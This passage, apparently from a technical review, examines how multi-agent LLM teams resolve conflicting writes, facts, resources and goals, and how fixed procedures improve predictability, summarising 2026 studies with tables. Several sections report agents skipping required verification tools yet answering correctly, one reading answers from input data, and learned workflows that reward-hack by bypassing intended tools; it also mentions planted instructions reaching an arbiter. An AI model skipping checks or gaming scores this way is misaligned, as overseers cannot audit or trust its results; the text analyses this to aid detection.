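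Preventing outdated reads didn't necessarily improve the work, either. In 600 runs where each agent had its own record to write, the results were coherent whether the agents had fresh or outdated information. In 180 runs where all agents wrote to one record, the check made the results worse. All of the final texts contradicted themselves with the check, compared with 85.6% without it. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including the ones that disagreed, while the system without checks discarded most contributions and some of the contradictions with them. A language model judged the coherence in both experiments, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the explanation is convincing. Khan advises against using S-Bus when agents write a single record together.

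Version checks look better in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, STORM, has a manager agent and up to eight engineer agents who write code in a shared folder. STORM rejects an engineer's change if any file the engineer has read has since been updated, and returns the current text with a list of what changed. The engineer then gets a short reservation on the file, so that two engineers can't keep invalidating each other's work.

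Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark that supplies the tests for 16 software packages but not the code that must pass them. They compared STORM with a single agent, with engineers who worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards, and with engineers who shared a folder and were simply told to stay out of each other's files. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with four engineers.

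| Arrangement | Average pass rate per package | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Shared folder, instruction only | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Separate copies, merged later | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| STORM without comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |
| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |

The "comments" are short notes engineers write to explain what each piece of code is for. Without them, STORM's lead over separate copies shrinks from 21.6 points to 2.0 on the share of all tests and from 18.7 to 7.1 on the average per package. Much of the gain therefore depends on engineers understanding each other's intentions, which a version number doesn't show. The designer of the company-report team could easily copy this by having each agent attach a one-line reason to every change.

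STORM's advantage over a single agent is less certain. The single agent had 100 steps, while each of the four engineers had up to 80 per task. Even so, the single agent had a better average per package with Qwen 3.6 Plus (by 4.8 points) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (by 2.0 points), although STORM still passed more tests overall.

STORM checks whole files, so it also refuses changes to unrelated parts of the same file. It can't stop an engineer from editing a file through the command line instead of the approved editing tool, so it isn't a kernel in the sense used here.

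### Contradictory facts

Before the kernel decides which of two claims is right, it must check that they are about the same thing. For example, revenue of 40 million for 2024 doesn't contradict revenue of 44 million for 2025. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that uses a key for this check. For software projects, the key consists of the component, the property, the code branch and the runtime environment. For company reports, it could consist of the registration number, the type of figure, the financial year and the currency.

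When two claims have the same key and different values, the memory compares them in three steps:

1. The claim with the stronger evidence wins. Evidence from a code change scores 60, a note written by a person 12 and an observation already marked as outdated 4, with 40 points added if the claim refers to a recorded change in the code.
2. If the scores are equal, the more recent claim wins.
3. If that doesn't settle it, a language model decides.

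The losing claim stays in the memory, marked as contested or superseded, so that a later reader can see that there was a dispute.

In the Tarnbrook case, the annual report outranks the trade magazine, so the system keeps the 40 million figure even though the magazine is newer. If Tarnbrook later publishes corrected accounts, the corrected figure replaces it, because the new accounts are as strong a source as the original report and more recent. A rule that always preferred the annual report on record would have kept the old number. Source strength is compared before recency because otherwise any new blog post could displace audited accounts. This order also means that a weaker source never prevails, however good the reasons it gives.

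Zhou and colleagues tested this ladder on invented software histories full of outdated notes. A reader answered 83% of questions correctly from the structured memory and 70% from the best running summary. On histories from a real software project, the reader scored 51% with the memory and 61% with a simple one-pass summary. The memory probably did worse there because of errors in turning text into claims. When they trained a smaller model for the separate steps, it compared claims perfectly on real project histories but scored 0.30 out of 1 at extracting them. Designers can therefore expect more errors from agents filing claims under the wrong year or company than from the ranking.

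The paper's most striking result, 97% accuracy on questions with contradictory sources, comes from a different part of the system, where a program detects conflicts and a language model resolves them without the scoring ladder. A model that only judged between the agents' answers reached 60%, and a majority vote reached 61%. The test had only 75 questions and used one model, Qwen3-Max, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

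### Limited resources

When several agents request the last two searches, there may be no fact that settles which of them should get them. Systems usually serve requests in the order they arrive, which favours whichever agent runs on the fastest model. If the collector asks first, it uses both searches to look for court documents, and no agent checks the revenue. If the analyst asks first, it uses one search to check the revenue and the collector gets the other. The client therefore receives a different report depending on which agent asks first, even though the agents need the same searches in both cases.

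In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of requests affects the outcome, using simple simulated agents on a grid where two agents can't occupy the same square. They took eight situations with six agents each and submitted the same requests in all 720 possible orders. When the program settled requests one by one, the order changed the outcome. Agents competing for squares ended up in four different arrangements, and agents moving in a line ended up in six. When the program collected all requests before deciding, each situation had a single outcome, as long as the priorities stayed the same.

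One way to handle collected requests is to refuse every request that conflicts with another. Chen and colleagues tested this method against four alternatives in longer tasks. In one task, six agents had to get through a doorway within 24 time steps. In another, four agents each had to visit a shared central point and return.

| Rule | Agents that finished, doorway | Agents that finished, central point | Agents refused at least eight times in a row, doorway |
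|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every conflicting request | 31.25% | 0% | 68.75% |
| Serve in order of arrival | 89.58% | 100% | 4.17% |
| Fixed priority | 91.67% | 100% | 7.64% |
| Lottery | 90.28% | 100% | 6.94% |
| Rotating priority | 88.89% | 100% | 8.33% |

When every conflicting request was refused, the order of requests no longer mattered, but most of the useful work did not get done. In the company reports example, both remaining searches would go unused because three agents wanted them. The other rules performed too similarly to rank. Order of arrival did about as well as the rest, so a designer has little reason to avoid it unless it matters that nobody can predict or explain which agent will win.

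The agents in these tests followed a script that kept sending them along the shortest path. A language model might step aside after the third refusal, so refusing everything could do less damage in practice. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with language models, but found no case in which two agents attempted valid moves to the same square. The evidence therefore doesn't show how language models respond to the rules.

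Fixed priority is easy to explain, but it always favours the same agents. That is right when one use is clearly more important, such as when one agent is checking a revenue figure and another is looking for a photograph of the headquarters. When the uses are equally important, a lottery or a rotation is fairer. The kernel should record the draw so that an auditor can reconstruct why an agent lost.

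### Incompatible goals

Agents with different goals can disagree even when they share all the facts and have plenty of resources. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe a smart home where agents for safety, energy, climate, privacy and other concerns may send conflicting commands to one device. The system resolves such conflicts in up to four stages:

1. If the safety agent is involved, its command wins.
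2. Otherwise an arbiter agent decides. It sees both commands, the readings from the devices, the residents' preferences and each agent's priority.
3. If the arbiter fails to answer, the agent with the better score for past performance wins.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the higher fixed priority wins.

The score in the third stage is

S = 0.6 × a × (1 − 0.5c) + 0.4 × p

where a is the share of the agent's past decisions that the system accepted, c is how often the agent was in conflict and p is its fixed priority. Suppose the energy agent (p = 0.6) has a = 0.9 and c = 0.4, while the climate agent (p = 0.5) has a = 0.95 and c = 0.1. The energy agent scores 0.67 and the climate agent 0.74, so the climate agent wins despite its lower priority.

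This formula penalises an agent for being in conflict, even if it was right each time. Acceptance can't offset the penalty, because the system accepted 99% to 100% of decisions with every model tested, so *a* hardly differs between agents. In the company-report team, an agent whose job is to object would see its score fall over time.

The safety stage also judges a command by which agent sent it rather than by what it does. The safety agent is a language model, and if it makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, its command still overrides the others. A kernel-level check on what the command does would be more reliable. The smart home has something similar for emergencies, since simple rules in the devices respond to smoke, gas and flooding without involving any agent.

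Rangila and colleagues report that their system resolved all conflicts, but this was guaranteed because the last stage always picks a winner. They tested the system in a simulated home but don't report how many conflicts occurred or whether the arbiter chose better than fixed priorities would have. The order of the stages is therefore a proposed design, without evidence that it leads to better choices.

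The best comparison of methods for incompatible goals comes from electricity supply. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues gave one agent the goal of cheap power and another the goal of keeping reserves for emergencies. The cost agent wanted to run diesel generators and discharge the batteries, and the resilience agent wanted to save the diesel and charge the batteries. Both used Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They settled their differences in one of three ways:

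- In negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly.
- With a mediator, a third language model collected proposals, suggested compromises and gave more weight to an agent that made concessions.
- Under the set procedure, an ordinary program computed each compromise by a formula, and the two agents replied with new proposals.

The formula takes a weighted average of the proposals. Each agent's weight is the distance between its first proposal and the last compromise, divided by the distance between its current proposal and the last compromise, so an agent gains weight as it gives ground. Suppose one agent wants a battery to supply 0.3 megawatts and the other wants it to take in 0.3, which counts as −0.3. The first compromise is 0. If the first agent now moves to 0.15 and the other doesn't move, a plain average would be −0.075, and the first agent would lose by being flexible. With weights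 of 2 and 1, the new compromise is

(2 × 0.15 + 1 × (−0.3)) / 3 = 0

so conceding costs it nothing. With only one device at stake, the compromise would stay at the midpoint for as long as each agent remained on its own side. With several devices the agents can trade, for example by giving way on diesel and holding out on batteries.

Poudel and colleagues ran each method 20 times for the same hour of a simulated day and compared the results with the midpoint of the two opening proposals. A score of 1 means an agent got its best possible outcome, and 0 means it got its worst.

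| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Set procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All three methods beat the midpoint, and negotiation gave both agents a better average result than the set procedure. According to Poudel and colleagues, more structure made the outcomes less variable and fairer but left possible gains unused. The averages show the unused gains but not the greater fairness, since the gap between the two agents is 0.07 under both negotiation and the set procedure, and 0.12 with the mediator. Negotiation may have favoured different agents in different runs, which would even out on average, but the paper shows the spread only in a plot.

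Runs could also end without agreement. In one run of the set procedure, the resilience agent made smaller and smaller concessions because it would not let the batteries discharge, and after ten rounds the program imposed its last compromise. Any negotiation between agents needs a limit and a default outcome like these. The default also affects the bargaining, because an agent that the default favors has no reason to concede.

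The company-report team could use the same sequence to decide whether to name a customer in a report, although averages don't help with that question. A kernel-level check would first rule out anything the client has marked confidential. The writer and the sender would then have three rounds to agree on a wording, such as "a large retail customer". If they failed, the report would leave the customer out.

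### Arbiter agents and fixed rules

An arbiter agent is most useful where a rule gives a plainly wrong answer. If the trade magazine's article quotes a notice from Tarnbrook correcting its own accounts, the ranking of sources still places the uncorrected annual report above the article, but an arbiter that reads the article can see why the magazine is right.

Evidence from 2026 on whether arbiters decide consistently is mixed. In the S-Bus experiments, language models judged whether an agent had used a record it had fetched. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A model judge and a human reached 0.93 on 93 clear cases, but 0.69 when borderline cases were included. Khan also attributes the disagreement between the models to borderline cases.

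That is a problem for arbiters because they get the borderline cases. If fixed rules settle every dispute with an obvious answer, a high rate of agreement on easy examples is weak evidence of how well arbiters will handle the disputes that remain.

A single model may still give consistent answers. When Zhou and colleagues ran LatticeMind twice on the same 50 questions, it got the same ones right both times. But those questions had clear answers and the system got 96% of them right, which left little room for variation. In a harder dispute, if an arbiter independently favours one side with a probability of 80% each time, two rulings on the same case will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

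Arbiters have biases too. In the LatticeMind experiments, the judging model's accuracy fell from 68% to 60% when the sources no longer had labels such as "authoritative source" and the prompt no longer hinted at which to trust. The model had been relying partly on the label, and an agent in a dispute can easily call its own source authoritative. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that models tend to approve mistakes they would make themselves, so an arbiter built on the same model as the analyst may side with the analyst for that reason alone.

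The designer can measure much of this before relying on an arbiter. They can take 50 past disputes whose right answers are known and have the arbiter decide each one twice, then again with the two claims in reverse order, and once more with the agents' names removed. If 3 verdicts change on a plain repeat and 12 change when the order is reversed, the order of the claims is affecting the decisions when it should be irrelevant. Scoring the arbiter and the fixed ranking against the known answers also shows whether the arbiter does better, a comparison missing from the smart-home study.

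Putting one arbiter in charge of all disputes also makes it a target for attack. It reads arguments from every agent, so a single planted instruction that reaches it could decide every conflict. If it goes offline, disputes pile up unless there is a fallback. A fixed rule has neither weakness, but a badly written one is wrong every time it applies, which is more often than an arbiter would be.

For the company-report team, it seems best to let fixed rules decide first and send only ties to the arbiter. The arbiter should choose only from the values the agents proposed, using the source passages. Its decision can go into the draft, but a person should approve the figure before it enters the register. The ranking also needs an exception for cases like Tarnbrook's correction, which would otherwise never reach the arbiter. One possibility is to let any agent challenge a ranking once per report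 if it can cite a passage that explains why the stronger source is wrong.

### Signs of trouble

Automatic methods can fail without producing an error message. The kernel's log shows three common failures.

**Deadlock.** The analyst holds the lock on the figures and waits for the report, while the writer holds the lock on the report and waits for the figures, so neither can continue. The kernel can detect this by recording which agent is waiting for which and looking for a circle, and it can break the circle by taking a lock away from one of them. It can also prevent deadlock by making every agent request locks in the same order, with the figures before the report.

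**Repeated retries.** Agents can also keep retrying the same change without making progress, which uses tokens and fills the log. Some refusals are normal. In STORM, the share of reviewed changes that the manager accepted fell from 81.2% with four engineers to 67.1% with eight, yet the team passed more tests. The number of consecutive refusals for one agent and one record is a better signal of a problem than the acceptance rate. After the third refusal, the kernel can reserve the record for that agent, as STORM does after the first, or send the dispute to a person.

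If the analyst wins 18 of 20 disputes with the checker, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two evenly matched agents would produce a result that lopsided about once in 2,500 times. The analyst may have better sources, or it may win because it answers faster, comes first in the prompt or runs on the same model as the arbiter. To find out, the designer can have a person decide ten of the disputes without knowing which agent made which claim. If the person sides with the checker in six of them, the method for settling disputes is at fault, and some of the team's finished reports probably contain the analyst's mistakes.

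## Fixing the order of steps and measuring the gain in predictability

Some conflicts arise only because agents can work in any order. The analyst and the writer can't overwrite each other's changes to the Tarnbrook report if the writer starts only after the analyst has finished. A fixed order also lets a reviewer know in advance what the team will do.

### Three ways to impose a procedure

Suppose every company report requires five steps: look up the registration number, fetch the annual report, search the court records, check the figures and write the draft.

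The designer can describe all five steps in the prompt. Software can guarantee that the model receives this text, but the model has to work out the next step each time, and it may skip a step or stop early.

A server can instead release the steps one at a time. The agent receives the next instruction only after reporting the result of the current one in a set format, so it can't read ahead, and every step leaves a record. But an agent can report a step it never carried out, unless the server also checks the log for the matching tool call.

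The third way is to write the procedure as ordinary code that calls the model only where the job needs judgement. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *LLM-as-Code*. For the company reports, the code might look like this:

```
for company in companies:
    number  = look_up_registration(company)
    report  = fetch_annual_report(number)
    cases   = search_court_records(number)
    serious = model("Could any of these cases threaten the company?", cases)
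    if serious:
        cases = fetch_full_judgments(cases)
    figures = check_figures(report)
    draft   = model("Write the report.", report, cases, figures)
```

The program searches the court records exactly once for every company on the list. The model classifies the cases as serious or not, and its answer may differ on another run, so the path can still vary at that one branch.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
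|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt | The model receives the procedure | The agent skips, repeats or reorders steps |
| One step at a time | Instructions arrive in order, and each needs a report before the next | The agent reports work it didn't do, or calls a tool before its turn |
| Code | Every step runs in the order and as often as the code requires | The model gives a wrong answer within a step, or the code itself is wrong |

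Qi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to summarise eight web pages. If the model chooses each step, it may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop too soon, whereas a three-line loop visits each page once. They add that small error rates compound over a long run. A model that picks the right next step 99% of the time gets 50 steps in a row right only 61% of the time, although this calculation overstates the problem because agents often correct their mistakes.

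Code also limits how much text the model has to read. In the design by Qi and colleagues, a call to the model includes the steps that led to it, but only a summary of finished side tasks. The text therefore grows with the number of levels in the program rather than the number of steps so far. If a summary omits a detail, every later step lacks it too, although the program keeps the full history for debugging.

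The order isn't always fixed in advance. A model's answer can trigger a function that makes further model calls, and an open-ended search can run as a loop in which the model picks each action and the program limits how many it can take. Qi and colleagues contrast this with plan-and-execute systems, where the model writes the plan and the software carries it out, including any mistakes. They concede that exploratory work with no known structure may go better when a model directs it.

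Qi and colleagues' experimental evidence is thin. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, their system completed 86.8% of tasks in at most 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps, and the best system they list scored 80.4%. But the comparison covers only three areas of the benchmark, and they didn't test their agent with the model in charge of the loop, so the gain could come from other parts of the agent. They also don't report how much repeated runs differ, although putting code in charge is supposed to reduce that variation.

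### One Step at a Time

The evidence for releasing one step at a time is much better. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared this method with putting the full procedure in the prompt. They used 13 groups of tasks from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of expert-written business procedures with simulated tools. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods, registering patients, inspecting aircraft, moderating content and detecting referral fraud. They tested four openly available models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model did each task once with each method, in 15,475 trials overall.

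Both methods used the same text, which marked requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD and named the exact tool for each step. In the baseline, the model received the whole text at the start.

The comparison uses two measures. Process adherence is the share of prescribed steps that a run carried out, but Schabert and Peters use a looser version: they count a run as adherent if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order. They define path consistency as the share of a task group's adherent runs that made the most common sequence of tool calls. The table shows their results for 12 of the 13 task groups, with the prompt first and the step-by-step method second. They left out the thirteenth group because its procedure branches too widely for the adherence measure.

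| Model | Adherent runs | Path consistency | Correct and adherent | Change in all correct answers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points | $0.004 → $0.010 |
| DeepSeek | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points | $0.023 → $0.058 |
| GLM | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points | $0.021 → $0.045 |
| Kimi | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points | $0.021 → $0.044 |

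Adherence rose for every model. The gains in path consistency are statistically significant only for DeepSeek and GLM. The three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. Ministral gave more, but the increase could be due to chance. About two thirds of Ministral's gain in the fourth column comes from answers it would have got right anyway but now reached by following the procedure.

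The result depends on the looser definition of adherence. If a run had to call every expected tool, step-by-step delivery would lower adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The stricter result isn't reliable either, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs. Schabert and Peters had to infer some of the lists from successful runs, which made whichever method supplied those runs look better.

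The step-by-step method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, since the model had to process the growing conversation again at every step. Kimi, for example, took 81 seconds per task instead of 37. Schabert and Peters didn't use caching, which lets a provider charge less for text the model has already processed, so the extra cost could be lower in practice.

### Right answers without the prescribed checks

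In one group of tasks, "know your business", the agent has to vet a business with a set of verification tools, which resembles the work of the company-report team. Schabert and Peters report that with the procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of these tools. However, their measure counts every run that called fewer than half of the tools, so a few of these runs may have made some checks.

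| Model | Correct answers that bypassed the checks, prompt | Same, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 22 of 50 (44%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| DeepSeek | 36 of 73 (49%) | 0 of 35 |
| GLM | 20 of 65 (31%) | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi | 34 of 71 (48%) | 0 of 54 |

An accuracy score can't reveal that an agent skipped its checks, because it compares only the final answer with the right one. Suppose 70 of 100 companies deserve approval. An agent that approves all 100 without looking scores 70%, and one that picks up hints in the application form may score higher. Both would look competent until a fraudulent company submitted a tidy form. The log would immediately show that no checks were recorded.

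An agent that skips the checks can even score higher than one that does them. With step-by-step delivery, DeepSeek's correct answers fell from 73 to 35 out of 90, but the number it reached by following the procedure hardly changed, from 37 to 35. The other 36 of the original 73 were unverified, so the firm couldn't have defended them to an auditor.

Schabert and Peters found a more extreme case in a group of warehouse tasks, which they excluded from their results. A faulty barcode tool's output differed from the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 59%. DeepSeek scored 45% when it received one step at a time and 57% with the whole procedure in the prompt, because it then ignored the tool and read the answer from the input data.

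Across all 12 groups, agents bypassed the procedure and still answered correctly in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials with the prompt and 0.2% to 0.3% with step-by-step delivery. Ministral's three remaining cases show that releasing steps in order doesn't force an agent to carry them out. For the company reports, the kernel should therefore release the next step only after its log contains the search or lookup that the current step requires.

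### Where step-by-step delivery helps and where it hurts

Step-by-step delivery helped most where agents had been ignoring the prompt. The share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure rose by an average of 39.8 points on detecting faked web traffic and by 13.3 on patient registration. In procedures without branches, the agents' paths became nearly identical. GLM took six different routes through the dangerous goods procedure with the prompt and only one with step-by-step delivery.

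Branching procedures often did worse. The average fell by 21.6 points on classifying videos and by 14.0 on one version of the referral fraud task. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the agent's inability to look ahead. If an agent knows that step seven involves a linked account, it can note the account number in step two, but it may not do so if it sees only step two. Path consistency stayed between 21% and 37% in two branching procedures, but this isn't a fault, because different cases should take different branches.

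The experiment can't show which part of the method produced the gains. Besides a fixed order, agents in the step-by-step version received shorter instructions and some extra advice with each step. Schabert and Peters also used the step-by-step records to correct errors in several procedures, working on the same tasks they later used for the comparison. This may have favoured the new method.

A separate test with DeepSeek suggests that the wording of a procedure matters more than how the agent receives it. With the procedure in the prompt, DeepSeek answered 61% of tasks correctly using the original wording and 83% using a more precise version. The improvement came with exact tool names, decision thresholds and instructions for unusual cases, while adding MUST and SHOULD had little effect. However, the share of correct answers that bypassed the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, presumably because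 a precise procedure also makes the answer easier to guess. A designer should probably rewrite the procedure first, since that costs almost nothing per run, and then check the log to see whether agents follow it.

### Counting paths over repeated runs

Schabert and Peters ran each task once per method, so their path consistency compares paths across different tasks. The designer has to repeat a task and count the different paths to find out whether a team takes the same path each time.

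Suppose the team prepares the Tarnbrook report ten times and follows one path six times, a second path three times and a third path once. Entropy summarises how spread out the runs are:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of runs on path i. Here

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

The designer then fixes part of the order, and nine of the next ten runs follow one path and one follows another. The entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. It would be 0 if all ten runs took the same path, and 1.58 with three equally common paths. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common paths, which is easier to interpret. This number falls from 2.5 before the change to 1.4 afterwards.

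Ten runs are weak evidence for such a change. If the team's true consistency had stayed the same, a gap at least as large as six runs against nine on the main path would still appear about 30% of the time. One run in ten on the second path is compatible with a true share from 0.3% to 45%, or an entropy of about 0.03 to 0.99 bits. Small samples also miss rare paths, which makes a system look more consistent than it is. A path the team takes 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and it could be the one where the sender files without approval.

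The result also depends on what counts as a different path. If the wording of each search query is part of the path, all ten runs will probably differ. If only the order of tools counts, most may look the same. Yagubyan (2026) measured both in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks with simulated tools. He compared the order of tools with this formula:

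similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

For example, "search, fetch, check, write" and "search, fetch, write" differ by one deletion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity in tool order across all pairs of runs was 0.87. The overlap between the details agents entered, such as dates and search terms, was only 0.69. The first difference between runs occurred in the first two steps 60% of the time.

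Runs that used different tools were also more likely to fail. Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time where the similarity was at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time where it was lower. Differences in the details of a request had no clear relation to success. A hard task can cause both failure and variation, so these results don't show that forcing agents to use the same tools makes them more accurate. The results of Schabert and Peters support this explanation, since their larger models followed the procedure more often without giving more correct answers.

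Yagubyan also checked how stable his measure is by splitting the runs in half and scoring each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.66, so even ten runs per task left a lot of noise. The models he tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, but this problem with small samples applies to any model.

### Measuring results and costs

Stable paths don't guarantee stable results. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results with

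C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. If the team reports the right revenue in six of ten runs, it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and with nine of ten it scores 0.64. A team that gets the figure wrong every time scores a perfect 1, so the measure is useful only next to accuracy. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives one reason why runs differ even at a temperature of zero: small differences in what a tool returns can send them down different paths.

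Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of costs as exp(−r), where r is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a report costs $2 on average with a standard deviation of $1, the score is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. A firm that sells reports at a fixed price may care more about predictable costs than about the order of searches. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving path consistency out of the overall score for open-ended creative work, where variety can be useful.

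Research has found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of new models, even as accuracy rose. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that the next model will produce consistent results across repeated runs.

### Fifteen settings between central and decentralised

A fixed order of steps does not determine how large each step should be or who should carry it out. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied both, using five agents that all ran on Qwen3-Next-80B. The experiment combined the same two systems in 15 proportions, whereas the Google experiment used five separate arrangements.

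A number d describes each setting. At d = 0, the whole task goes to a central manager, which plans the work, chooses agents and reviews their results. At d = 1, it goes to a decentralised system in which the agent holding a task decides whether to do it, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator first splits the task and then sends each piece to one of the two systems at random:

- For d up to 0.5, the pieces are small, and each goes to the decentralised system with probability 2d.
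- For d above 0.5, the pieces are larger, and the probability is 2d − 1.

At d = 0.5, every piece goes to the decentralised system, while at d = 0.5001 almost every piece goes to the central one, so d doesn't measure freedom on a smooth scale.

Peng and colleagues tested agents that kept experience from earlier practice. They used five benchmarks with agents that had practised on puzzles from BBH, and also tested MMLU-Pro with agents that had practised on MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows the average share of correct answers. The last column divides the run-to-run variance with larger pieces by the variance with smaller ones.

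| Case | Central (d = 0) | Decentralised (d = 1) | Best setting | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 0.217 | 0.953 | 0.953 at d = 1 | 1.1 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.619 | 0.481 | 0.667 at d = 0.6 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions, practice on BBH | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.856 at d = 0.5 | 3.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on MMLU-Pro | 0.705 | 0.643 | 0.848 at d = 0.25 and d = 0.5001 | 1.2 |
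| RBench-T, graduate-level questions | 0.558 | 0.554 | 0.730 at d = 0.5001 | 2.4 |
| SMFR, problems with two investors | 0.243 | 0.042 | 0.411 at d = 0.0001 | 4.0 |

An intermediate setting did best in five of the six cases, but this doesn't mean that a mixture of central and decentralised work is best. The winning settings on SMFR and RBench-T sent almost everything to the central manager. In the first MMLU-Pro case, the decentralised system alone did best. A real mixture was the sole winner only on AIME, where it beat an almost purely central setting by less than one point.

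In all the intermediate settings, a coordinator splits the task before work starts. On BBH, the central manager got 21.7% right when it received whole tasks and 75.0% at d = 0.0001, where it did nearly the same work after the coordinator had split the task. Peng and colleagues caution that splitting may explain part of the gains, but they can't isolate its effect because the intermediate settings also change how the system carries out the pieces and combines the results. The two ends of the scale still differ greatly. Decentralised coordination is far ahead on BBH and nearly useless on SMFR, so a designer who tested only one of these benchmarks would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

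### Larger pieces and less stable results

The variance was higher with larger pieces in all six cases, by factors of about 1.1 to 4.0. A factor of 4.0 in variance means that the standard deviation was about twice as large. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent with a larger piece makes more decisions, so a small early difference has more chances to change the outcome.

These ratios come from three runs per setting, or two in the second MMLU-Pro case. With three runs, the true variance of a single setting could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 40 times the estimate. Pooling the settings narrows this range, but a ratio would still need to exceed roughly 3.5 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

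Only SMFR reaches that level, and its ratio depends almost entirely on one setting, d = 0.9999, where the score ranged from 0.094 to 0.417 between runs. Without that setting, the published ranges imply a ratio of about 0.9, so larger pieces would no longer look less stable. All six ratios point the same way, which is still some evidence that larger pieces are less stable, but a designer shouldn't rely on the size of any ratio.

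For the company reports, the easiest change to try is replacing the single instruction to research Tarnbrook with a fixed list of small tasks, such as "find the latest annual report" and "list open court cases". The agents can still decide among themselves who takes which task.

### Fixed workflows written by people and by models

Writing a procedure as code takes work, so the results need to justify it. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed workflows for 19 tasks in finance, medicine, planning and other fields with an agent that had the same tools but chose its own steps. The workflows took about six weeks to write. Both the workflows and the agent used DeepSeek-V3.1.

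The fixed workflows scored 0.64 on average and cost $0.70 per 100 tasks, while the agent scored 0.56 and cost $1.66. The difference was largest on questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and income tax (0.50 against 0.15), where the right procedure is known in advance. The agent scored higher on seven tasks, though often only slightly. These included working out dates (0.93 against 0.84), word problems with tables (0.97 against 0.90) and, by a small margin, customer service. A single model call with a well-written prompt also averaged 0.56, so the agent's freedom to plan did not raise its average score above that of a much simpler method.

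The comparison somewhat favours the fixed workflows, because Kumar and colleagues tuned them by hand but gave the agent a standard prompt and tools they had designed for the workflows.

Models then wrote the workflows. In one method, a strong coding model wrote a program based on records of successful runs. In another, a supervising model read the failures, edited the program and kept the changes that improved the score. The average score across eight tasks was 0.55 for workflows written by people, 0.67 for programs based on successful runs, and up to 0.76 for programs from the editing method.

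The gains are probably smaller than they look. For the editing method, Kumar and colleagues report the best of several versions on the same data they used to choose it, which inflates the score. On three of the eight tasks, the coding models wrote programs that used no language model. These programs, some with hundreds of steps, extracted the data with text patterns and searched for a solution. On trip planning, this raised the score from 0.21 to as much as 1.00. On the five other tasks, workflows designed by people averaged 0.64, and the learned ones averaged between about 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the method and the tools.

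Kumar and colleagues call these shortcuts "reward hacking" because the programs bypassed the tools that the designer meant them to use. Most of the shortcuts also worked on new examples, so they may simply be the better method for trip planning, but they wouldn't be for a background check. If company size predicts most reviewers' verdicts, a learned workflow could use it instead of searching court records and still score well. This shortcut would at least be easier to find than a check that an agent skips in only some runs, since it's in the code and happens every time. Someone still has to read that code before it goes into use, and hundreds of steps of text patterns are hard to read.

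### What a fixed order costs

The delay and cost depend on the method. In experiments by Schabert and Peters, releasing one step at a time more than doubled time and cost. The hand-written workflows of Kumar and colleagues, however, were cheaper than a free agent. Code saves money because the model doesn't have to decide what to do next. It can also run independent steps, such as searches of different sources, at the same time.

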